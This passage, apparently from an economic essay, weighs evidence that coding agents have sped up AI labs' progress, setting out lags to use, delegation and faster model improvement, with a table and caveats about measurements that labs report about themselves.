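If the hopes for AI were false, the pace of progress would not have changed. METR's estimate of 1.9 times is evidence against false hopes at Anthropic. The evidence at OpenAI is weaker. OpenAI's use of agents has grown many times over since August 2025. In that period, its frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year on its own version of the Epoch index, 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the whole industry since late 2024. The comparison probably understates the change, because the two periods overlap and the industry figure includes OpenAI's models.

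Mismeasurement usually means that statistics understate real gains, but a lab's measurements could overstate them. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising code against a clear target, from broad ones that are useful across the economy. Agents may improve models fastest on tasks where success is easy to verify, and most tests measure those same tasks. A lab's index could then accelerate while its models' usefulness to customers grew no faster than before.

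The idea that a few firms capture the gains at their rivals' expense explains poor profits better than it explains slow progress. If every lab speeds up by the same amount, models improve for everyone, but no lab pulls ahead and each must still pay for its agents.

Implementation lags fit some of what labs report. Staff spend more of their sessions setting up and supervising agents, and both labs had to build automated reviewers or secure environments around them. This is the kind of intangible investment the J-curve describes. But the J-curve predicts weak results at first, and METR found faster progress during the same months. Either this work slowed the labs only a little, or the gains from helping researchers came quickly enough to hide the slowdown.

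### Three lags

"Lag" covers three successive delays at a lab: before staff start using an agent, before they hand it whole tasks, and before the lab's models improve faster as a result. Times in the table start from the release of each lab's coding agent, Claude Code in February 2025 and Codex in May 2025.

| Lag | What marks its end | Length so far |
|---|---|---|
| To use | Staff do most of their AI work with agents | About 7 months for OpenAI's engineers, 11 for its lawyers and recruiters |
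| To delegation | Agents lead most research work | More than 18 months at Anthropic, where Claude led 26 percent in August 2026 |
| To faster progress | Models improve measurably faster | Between 8 and 20 months at Anthropic |

The estimate of use is the most reliable because the labs record use directly, though they measure it in tokens rather than work done.

The delay before delegation has not ended, so the record gives only its minimum length. Part of it is probably not delay at all, because researchers who keep long tasks to themselves may be right that agents cannot do them reliably yet. Anthropic cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026, could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours, but those tests count a task length as within reach if the model succeeds half the time. In October, OpenAI's agents working on their own completed only 35 percent of real research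 tasks lasting four to eight hours. The tests use tasks with clear goals and automatic scoring, while a researcher's request may leave out much of what the agent needs to know.

The range for faster progress comes from METR's comparison, which covers the year after October 2025 but does not show when the acceleration began. METR's attribution of most of it to AI is also very uncertain. But if progress sped up early in that year, it did so before February 2026, when Claude's share of Anthropic's research leadership reached 1 percent. The faster progress would then have come from AI that assisted researchers, and a lab could benefit without handing over its research to AI. Work that agents led in August will mostly show up in later models, since training and testing a model takes months.

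All three estimates come from two companies that sell the agents they are measuring. Both chose what to publish, and their staff are probably more willing to try agents than people elsewhere. The agents also kept improving, so each lag includes both slow adoption and time spent waiting for a better tool, as the early tractor figures did. Separating the two would require tracking the use of an agent that stayed the same, but no lab keeps the same agent for long.

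Two years is also too short to show whether the use of agents will level off once they have taken over code, monitoring and technical help, or spread into planning. The early part of the adoption curve looks much the same either way.

Other firms will probably face delays at least as long as the labs'. Like a lab, a bank that wants agents to assess loans has to check their work and limit the damage they could do. It also has to choose a supplier, connect old systems, train its staff and satisfy its regulator. But a bank rarely runs short of chips, so a faster analyst there does not have to wait to run an experiment.
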